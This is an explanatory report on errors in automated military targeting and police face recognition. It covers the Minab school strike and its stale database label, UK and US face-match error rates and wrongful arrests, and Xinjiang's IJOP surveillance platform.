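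| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notes changes at the site | The Decoder |
| 2022 | New walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it | The Washington Post |
| December 2025 | People are visible in front of the school, which appears to have new paint | Amnesty International |

The school was also easy to find without satellites because it had been visible on the internet for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

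The analyst entered the 2019 note in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. Senator Kaine's office complained in a letter that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target despite the analyst's concerns.

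Old pictures are only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. Pictures from 2019 could not have shown the walls built in 2022, but the new entrances and the play area already existed. If the imagery was that old, reviewers probably had some evidence of the change and either missed it or never compared the pictures with earlier ones.

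Minab was an unusual case of distribution shift because the building's use changed while its label in the official database stayed the same. Maven's detectors had failed in Ukraine for a different reason, which was that snow changed the scenery. A more accurate detector would not necessarily have helped in Minab. If developers had tested one against the official database, they would have counted the correct answer, "school", as an error.

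### How quickly labels go stale

Even a list with no errors becomes less accurate if nobody updates it. Let c be the share of military sites that pass into civilian use each year. After t years, the share of labels that are still right is:

share still right = (1 − c)^t

If c is 1% (an invented figure), a list of 1,000 sites that was once perfect would decay as follows:

| Years since the last real check | Labels still right | Wrong labels |
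|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 7 | 93.2% | 68 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 96 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 182 |

Even the last row is plausible. According to The Decoder, some of the US military's target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Given this decay, the earlier rule for weighing errors can be used to set an expiry date for a label. At the 90% threshold from the earlier examples, a label would expire after about ten and a half years. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, a ratio that seems modest for a building that may hold more than a hundred children, it would expire after one year.

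A real system would need different rates for different kinds of site, and a new entrance or wall should make a label expire sooner. The expiry date should also be set from the newest evidence rather than the newest review. Reviewers who confirm a label from the same old pictures have learned nothing about the building's present use, so their approval should not extend the date.

This is also a calibration problem. People should become less confident in a label as it ages, but an entry such as "naval facility" looks the same ten years after an analyst writes it, unless the software displays its age.

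### The checks before the strike

Cohen's sources said that the US military did have something like an expiry date, because critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. They said senior commanders were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war, bypassed these warnings for "expediency", and approved strikes including the one on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on the same CNN reporting, adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. If these sources are right, the military's software could flag a label as old, but commanders could still use it.

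Other checks should have come earlier. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes the usual route for a fixed target, based on interviews with former military leaders:

1. Analysts add the site to a list that the US has compiled over decades and that US Central Command maintains.
2. Military lawyers scrutinise the list. They would have removed a site that they knew to be a school.
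3. Reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.
4. If the reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images of the site.

The image comparison could have exposed the changes, but reviewers would normally request it only if something already looked wrong. It is unclear whether anyone requested it, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

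Staff choose fixed targets like the Minab base in advance, and they had years to correct this label. The pace of the war was a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and no one could investigate a building in that time. But time pressure better explains why commanders might have ignored warnings just before the war than why the label was still wrong by then.

Cuts to specialist staff may have removed another safeguard. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Defense Department hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under a plan it adopted in 2022, and that the Trump administration later eliminated the positions. Officials told The Intercept (2026) in August that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Neither figure shows that these people would have reviewed the Minab site, but misidentification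 was a large part of the problem they worked on. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

### Why several checks can fail together

Several layers of review can protect much less than they seem to. If three reviewers each catch 80% of wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of wrong labels get past all three. But if they all rely on the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same errors, and in the worst case 20% get through, as many as with one reviewer.

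People may also check less carefully when they know that others will check too. If each of the three reviewers now catches only 40% of wrong labels, about 22% get past all three even if their mistakes are independent. That is slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss.

Both problems probably contributed at Minab. A lawyer who reads "IRGC naval base" can judge whether a naval base is a lawful target, but relies on analysts to know whether the site is one. Reviewers in the last two days rely on the list, and a commander may take the reviewers' and the lawyer's approval as evidence that the intelligence is sound. They can all do their jobs reasonably well without anyone asking what the building is used for now. What each group assumed about the others is inferred from the process, and the unreleased inquiry may contradict it.

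Misplaced trust explains the bypassed warnings less well. A commander who overrides an alert has learned that nobody has checked the intelligence recently. The commander may still hope that an earlier reviewer would have caught any serious problem, but that is closer to accepting a known risk than to misplaced trust.

### Whether AI was to blame

Critics suspected AI within days of the strike. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, instead blamed analysts for missing changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or for failing to add it to the database. They also said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the school was part of a fixed site already on file. Crootof, a law professor, agrees that blaming the technology would be a mistake and faults the way the Pentagon selects targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general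 who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Later reporting gives AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review as saying that investigators had found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's summary of the investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), goes further than the findings because it mentions only one of the four causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

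Both accounts could be right. Maven could have recommended the site because the official database listed it as a naval base. The software would then have passed on a human error, and people would have trusted its recommendation without checking the evidence behind it. Albergotti's sources have a good case that AI didn't create the wrong label, but AI could still have played a part in the strike. Albergotti was also writing six months before Bloomberg's account of the review appeared.

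It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff could not have handled nearly as many targets that day without it. With a shorter list, planners might have left out the Minab base, or reviewers might have had time to look at it properly. But The New York Times (2026) reported that President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, so planners might have included a naval base even on a much shorter list.

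The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. If the error came from the database, this difference matters little for this strike, because any model that relied on the entry could have repeated the error.

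David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. That is likely, but a person who makes the final decision can still rely too much on the software. A log of what reviewers saw, whether they opened recent imagery and how long they spent on the site would be better evidence. If they accepted Maven's recommendation without looking further, automation bias is a plausible explanation, but so is an order to move quickly.

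### The inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, a US official told Associated Press (2026). Within a week, according to Cohen's sources, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to explain what happened. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database, almost always does this work, but by early July nobody had asked it to.

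A US official defended the decision to CNN, saying that a separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Cohen's other sources disagreed. The official's position has some merit, because the DIA would have been examining an error in its own database. But an outside investigator could have used the DIA's analysis as evidence without letting the agency decide who was at fault.

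The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The US official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of missteps. Cohen's sources said that, meanwhile, only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews. US forces were still striking Iran, and commanders who might have used this information to avoid similar mistakes did not have it.

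According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the findings would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. By June he was saying "mistakes are made", and in July he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

Nobody outside the military can tell how many other old labels led to strikes. The Intercept reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. That figure counts investigations rather than mistakes, so it is not an error rate. The deaths at Minab were impossible to overlook, but a missile that hits an empty house listed as a barracks may never prompt an inquiry. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the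 greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission ruled out that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. This is compatible with a stale label, because missiles aimed at the building would have hit the intended place even though people were wrong about what it was. According to Crust News, the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions,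 which the law of war requires.

### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have been asking about AI's role since March. In a letter quoted by Common Dreams, House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. In June, senators proposed withholding much of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon submitted the investigation and other overdue reports, according to WOKV.

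The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on 16 September on the wider subject of military AI and human rights. Witnesses there said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to make sure a target is legitimate. He also warned that design flaws can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed questions lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection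 of civilians.

### What the military changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven platform since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, which suggests that the earlier version did not do these things reliably. The military also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

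Software is well suited to this task because a false alarm leads only to a second look. If software checked the list of 1,000 sites with 68 stale labels, and flagged 90% of the stale labels and 10% of the others, it would flag 154 sites. Only 61 of those would have changed use, a precision of 40%. At half an hour per site, 20 analysts could check all 154 in less than four hours. The software would miss the other seven stale labels.

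The flags will help only if someone has to act on them. Commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings, and they could bypass new ones just as easily. A stricter system would block a strike on any flagged site until an analyst had checked recent evidence. This would delay some attacks on real military targets. The delay would usually matter little for a fixed base, but a mobile missile launcher could be gone before the analyst finished.

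Maven still cannot correct the official database. An analyst who discovers a school while using Maven therefore has to get the database entry changed separately, or the old label may reappear the next time someone draws up a target list. Similarly, the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 left a note in one system while the wrong label stayed in another.

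## Face recognition in British and American policing

A police face search produces a new label every time an officer runs one, unlike the wrong label on the school in Minab, which stayed in a military database for about ten years. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the police inspectorate, reports that UK police searched stored photographs 291,341 times in the year to March 2026. The evidence is much better than for the military systems, because a public laboratory has measured the error rates of the main British system and published them by ethnic group, sex and age.

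### How a face search works

The template that face recognition software makes from a face is a vector, or list of numbers. Developers train the software so that two photographs of the same person give similar vectors and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. A common measure of similarity between vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

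The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers rather than two. Vendors scale their scores differently, so 0.8 from one product does not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

Police mostly use face recognition to search for one face among many, whereas a phone that unlocks for its owner makes a single comparison, called one-to-one verification. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture from a crime, such as a CCTV still, and the software returns the most similar photographs from a stored gallery. Live systems compare every passer-by's face with a watchlist. Officers can also photograph someone in the street and search for that face on the spot.

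False matches become more common as the gallery grows. Let q be the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and N the number of photographs in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

Computer Weekly reports results from a 2023 test of software made by the Japanese company NEC. At one threshold, the system falsely matched one person in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 images, and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Both figures fit a q of one in 60 million. With the same q, larger galleries would give these results:

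| Images in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 60 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 180,000 | 0.3% |
| 19 million | 27% |

A threshold that is strict enough for a street camera can therefore be far too loose for a national database.

### Testing the Police National Database

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people they detained. Forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month using Cognitec software, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025.

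For the test described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images. Nearly all of these were real custody photographs, divided equally between women and men from three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the gallery in 3,513 searches, and the software ranked the right person first in all but three of them. Without a threshold, however, it also returns candidates, all of them wrong, when the person is not in the gallery.

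The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the gallery. The false positive rate here is the share of these searches that returned anyone above the threshold. The first row of the table gives the hit rate, which is the share of people in the gallery whom the software found. The other rows give false positive rates.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
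|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False positives, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
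| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The software tends to give higher scores to images of two different Black women than to images of two different white women, so the same threshold produces very different error rates. At 0.80, searches for Black women returned a wrong person about 100 times as often as searches for white women. The exact ratio is uncertain because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, but the laboratory found the differences between white volunteers and the other two groups too large to be plausibly due to chance.

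The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio between Black and white women falls to about five, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. A force that lowered its threshold could report that the ratio had improved while many more Black women appeared as false matches.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but made the miss rates unequal, with the software failing to find 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. Separate thresholds for each group could even out the errors, but someone would have to judge the ethnicity and sex of the person in a blurred picture before running the search.

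The same similarity score can be much stronger evidence for one group than for another, because the score is not the probability that two faces belong to the same person. Suppose one search in ten is for someone who is in the gallery, and an officer sees a match with a score above 0.80. Under the laboratory's error rates at that threshold, the match is the right person about 99% of the time if the search is for a white woman, but only about 53% of the time if it is for a Black woman.

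These rates would be different in the real database, which is about 100 times larger than the test gallery and has a different mix of people. If its photographs followed the arrest figures the laboratory quotes, it would hold about 190,000 images of Black women, roughly six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. False matches are usually between people of the same sex and ethnic group, so the larger gallery would raise the rate for white men much more than for Black women. The real database would produce many more false positives overall than the test, but the gap between groups could be narrower.

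Newer software should help. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had already improved on the version the police were using. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia and says that police can use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. In late 2025 the department expected it to be in operation in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that forces can start introducing it in 2027.

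### Why police asked for the lower threshold

The police knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the next month. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, which its deputy commissioner called disappointing in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

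The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software found people who were in the test gallery more than 99% of the time. That rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. The inspectorate reports that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, which also suggests a low threshold.

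The forces' complaint was reasonable only if many of the lost leads were correct. The table shows what the fall from 56% to 14% would imply if the higher threshold produced no false matches and the lower one found everyone who was in the database.

| Share of true matches that the higher threshold keeps | Searches for someone in the database | Searches with leads that include the right person, at the lower threshold |
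|---|---|---|
| 92%, as in the laboratory at 0.90 | 15% | 27% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 25% | 56% | 100% |

If crime-scene pictures scored like the laboratory's photographs, almost three quarters of the searches with leads would have pointed only to innocent people. But the test photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, whereas a CCTV still may be dark or taken from above. Poor pictures usually score lower even when the match is right, so the higher threshold probably lost many real suspects. This difference in picture quality is a distribution shift, and it makes the laboratory's hit rates too optimistic for police work.

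The police could find out which row is closest to the truth by following up a random sample of searches at both thresholds. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* found that almost 98% of Police Scotland's searches produced no match or lead, which favours the pessimistic reading. If Scottish searches returned candidates about as often as searches elsewhere, officers must have rejected nearly all the candidates.

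Police forces can fairly reply that a lead only prompts a second look. Under the earlier rule for weighing errors, a low threshold makes sense when a mistake wastes a few minutes of an officer's time, as long as someone actually checks. The Home Office relies on this argument. It requires a trained operator and then an investigating officer to examine each match, and the investigator must find other evidence before acting.

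His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, the police watchdog for England and Wales, found in November 2026 that this did not always happen. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some did too little to corroborate matches, and in a few cases officers relied on them so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. CaraComp adds that forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

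The operator and the investigator compare the same two photographs, so they are not independent checks either. The software has picked the most similar face out of millions, so a wrong candidate will often look a lot like the person in the picture. Experiments have measured how often people accept such candidates, and EU law requires two people to confirm some matches. An alibi or a fingerprint is a better check because it does not depend on appearance.

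The chiefs' council had no reports of wrongful arrests from database searches as of November 2025. By June 2026, the campaign group Big Brother Watch was citing the case of a man police had wrongly arrested because of a face match, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Forces that keep poor records of their searches are also unlikely to know about every mistake.

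### Live cameras: many arrests and few false alerts

Live scanning has a much better record. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, in UK 173 arresti durante test ma è polemica* (2026) reports the Met's statement that the system misidentified only one person.

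If each arrest began with a correct alert, more than 99% of the alerts were correct. The share may have been higher, because a correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them.

Live scanning does better than database searches mainly because the watchlist is much shorter, so each face has fewer chances of a false match.

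The figures leave out the miss rate, since nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the cameras. A low false positive rate also does not guarantee useful results. Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces in London with one false positive and no arrests. The Home Office says that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the year before, but it gives no comparison with similar areas without cameras, so the cameras may not have caused the fall.

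The official standard allows a much higher rate of false alerts than these results show. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) cites a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. At that limit, Croydon could have had about 470 false alerts alongside its 173 arrests. If every correct alert had led to an arrest, only 27% of alerts would have been correct. Limiting the share of alerts that are wrong would protect the public better, because police stop people in response to alerts.

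A low overall rate of false alerts can hide a difference between groups. The Met reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and eight of the ten people were Black. If 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about one time in 80. The software may have been biased. Another possible explanation is that Black people were overrepresented on the watchlist, which would have given Black passers-by more chances of a false match even with unbiased software.

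Essex Police paused its face recognition deployments after a University of Cambridge study. It then received results from a National Physical Laboratory test, which found no statistically significant bias at three thresholds. Both studies found that site conditions affected how well the system identified people.

### What the courts decided

One of the Met's false alerts concerned Shaun Thompson, a London community worker. A live system mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, according to Wilding and Boffey. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* adds that they threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. Brothers are hard for both the software and the officer to tell apart, because both rely on appearance.

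Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. In April 2026 the judges found the policy lawful in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The case concerned whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) points out that this narrow question left significant issues unanswered. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether the system treats groups equally or whether officers check alerts properly.

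An earlier challenge succeeded in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached privacy, data protection and equality laws (Liberty Investigates, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). Forces stopped live scanning for nearly two years but kept searching the national database. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live scanning, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office.

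In November 2026 the government promised a law specifically on police face recognition, with independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. An enforceable testing rule might have prevented the secrecy over the database. But testing alone would not have settled the dispute over the threshold, because police chiefs already had the test results when they went back to the lower setting.

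### Wrongful arrests in the United States

By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans wrongfully arrested after a false face match. Reporters have since described at least three more. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always tell defendants that a face search led to their arrest. There is also no reliable count of searches, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

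Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, was one of the first people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. Michigan State Police matched a blurry image of a man stealing watches to Williams's old driving licence photograph. A Detroit detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen only footage of the theft. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

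A line-up held after a face search mostly repeats the software's test rather than checking it independently, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the thief. In an invented example, a witness picks the real thief 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent man 10% of the time. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up, a pick raises the probability of guilt to 86%. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, a pick raises it only to 55%.

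Officers have also misread the score. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon after software reported a 93% match, and prosecutors later dropped the case. If five people in a gallery each scored 93% against the same picture, at most one of them could be the person in it, so their average chance of being that person could not exceed 20%.

The software made the original error in all these cases, but The Washington Post found that officers could probably have avoided most of the eight arrests by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up DNA and fingerprints.

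Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Before showing a suspect's photograph to a witness, officers need independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

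These rules directly address the cause of Williams's arrest, since the detective had only the match when the line-up took place. They would work even if the software did not improve, but they apply only in Detroit. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) after a face search and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. His phone's location data put him miles from the crime. In another case, covered by CaraComp, a grandmother spent six months in jail after a wrong match.

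The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants to go further than Detroit. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, calls the technology too dangerous for police to use, even if it is fully accurate. Wrongful arrests support only part of this argument, because better evidence rules could prevent many of them. The other part is an objection to surveillance, which applies even when face recognition is accurate.

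### Mobile Fortify

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government photographs and returns a name and immigration details. The technology news site 404 Media, which revealed the app in June 2025, reported that it could search about 200 million images.

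A search that large needs a very strict threshold. At the British test's rate of one false match per 60 million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would return a false match for 96% of people who were not in them. Reducing that to one person in 1,000 would require a rate of about one in 200 billion. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says the app uses a high matching threshold, but this does not establish the error rate. In early 2026, 404 Media reported an officer's testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same woman in Oregon.

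ICE's instructions about what to do with a match are more worrying than the threshold. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in October 2025 that ICE officials treated a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status and said an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing US citizenship. This is a secondhand account from a political opponent, so it is weaker evidence than the written instructions would be. If it is accurate, ICE's rule is the opposite of Detroit's, which requires independent evidence before officers act on a match.

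An officer who follows such a rule cannot correct a false match, even when the person is holding the evidence. The officer also cannot correct a true match to an outdated record. If someone has become a citizen since the government last updated their file, the app could identify them correctly and still give the wrong immigration status. The attack in Minab was similar in that the US military hit the building it had intended to hit.

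## Xinjiang's policing platform: a system that does what its owner wants

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a computer system that police use in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. It combines surveillance data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate and possibly detain. The platform often identified people correctly and flagged them for something they had done, such as taking a phone call from abroad, but the act was usually legal. This differs from the wrongful arrests in Detroit and New York, where face recognition picked out the wrong man.

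The best evidence of how the platform works comes from the phone app that connects officers to it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the organisation obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, help reverse engineer it. The analysis is strong evidence of the app's instructions to officers in late 2017, when the developers released that version. It is weaker evidence about the central system, because the researchers had no password and never connected to its servers.

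### From data to a flag

The platform draws on street cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones. It tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles. It also receives electricity readings, as well as records from petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card. Officials who visit homes add details such as height, blood type, car colour and religious status. The platform links this information to each person's national identity number.

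The app's code lists 36 "person types" for special attention. Some concern religion, such as unofficial imams and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Most have no direct connection with religion or ethnicity, such as people who stopped using a smartphone, used an abnormal amount of electricity, or seldom used their front door. The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype.

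Much of the system seems to consist of simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform sends an officer to find out why. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, described it to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement. The rules are visible in the app, but the central system could also use learned scores that the researchers could not see.

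An officer receives each flag as an "investigative mission". For unusual electricity use, the app shows the meter readings and the officer looks for the reason. A menu offers explanations such as new appliances, renovation, farming, or tools with no reasonable domestic use. The officer then records whether the police should investigate further. When a checkpoint detects someone on a list, the code allows for three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately.

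### What happened to the people flagged

The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017, according to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017).

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
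| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" meant an internment camp. At most about 2% of the people flagged could have been cleared that week. In Kashgar, the prefecture with the most flags, all 16,354 people flagged were sent to the camps, put under surveillance or listed as "unable to be detained", so officials there apparently cleared nobody.

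ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* says that the bulletin and related files came through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, and that several experts and unnamed intelligence sources confirmed them. Some prefecture figures in the English translation do not add up, but the discrepancies are too small to change the overall picture.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analyses the "Aksu List", a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture that names more than 2,000 people and gives reasons for individual detentions. One woman, whom the organisation calls Ms T, was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers rang the number and reached her sister. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being born after the 1980s.

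The spreadsheet came from an anonymous source, but relatives abroad recognised 18 of the names, and photographs from the same source had coordinates inside a known camp. The spreadsheet is good evidence of why officials detained people, but it lists only detainees, so it cannot show how many flagged people officials let go.

*The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) examines another leaked file, which gives the reasons for 311 internments. The file dates from a later stage, when officials were deciding whether to release people, and repeatedly mentions the platform. No source shows how many of Xinjiang's detentions began with a flag. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) reports on a leaked speech that supports estimates that one to two million people had been interned by the late 2010s.

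### The Chinese government's account

China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the centres were for vocational training, that trainees' personal freedom was fully guaranteed, and that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. The government also says it has arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

Before the campaign, riots in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and attacks from 2013 killed dozens more. But three years without attacks cannot show that the platform prevented them, because the government was also interning people on a vast scale and restricting travel. The claim about personal freedom is hard to reconcile with the leaked camp manual, which requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors.

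### Use in 2025 and 2026

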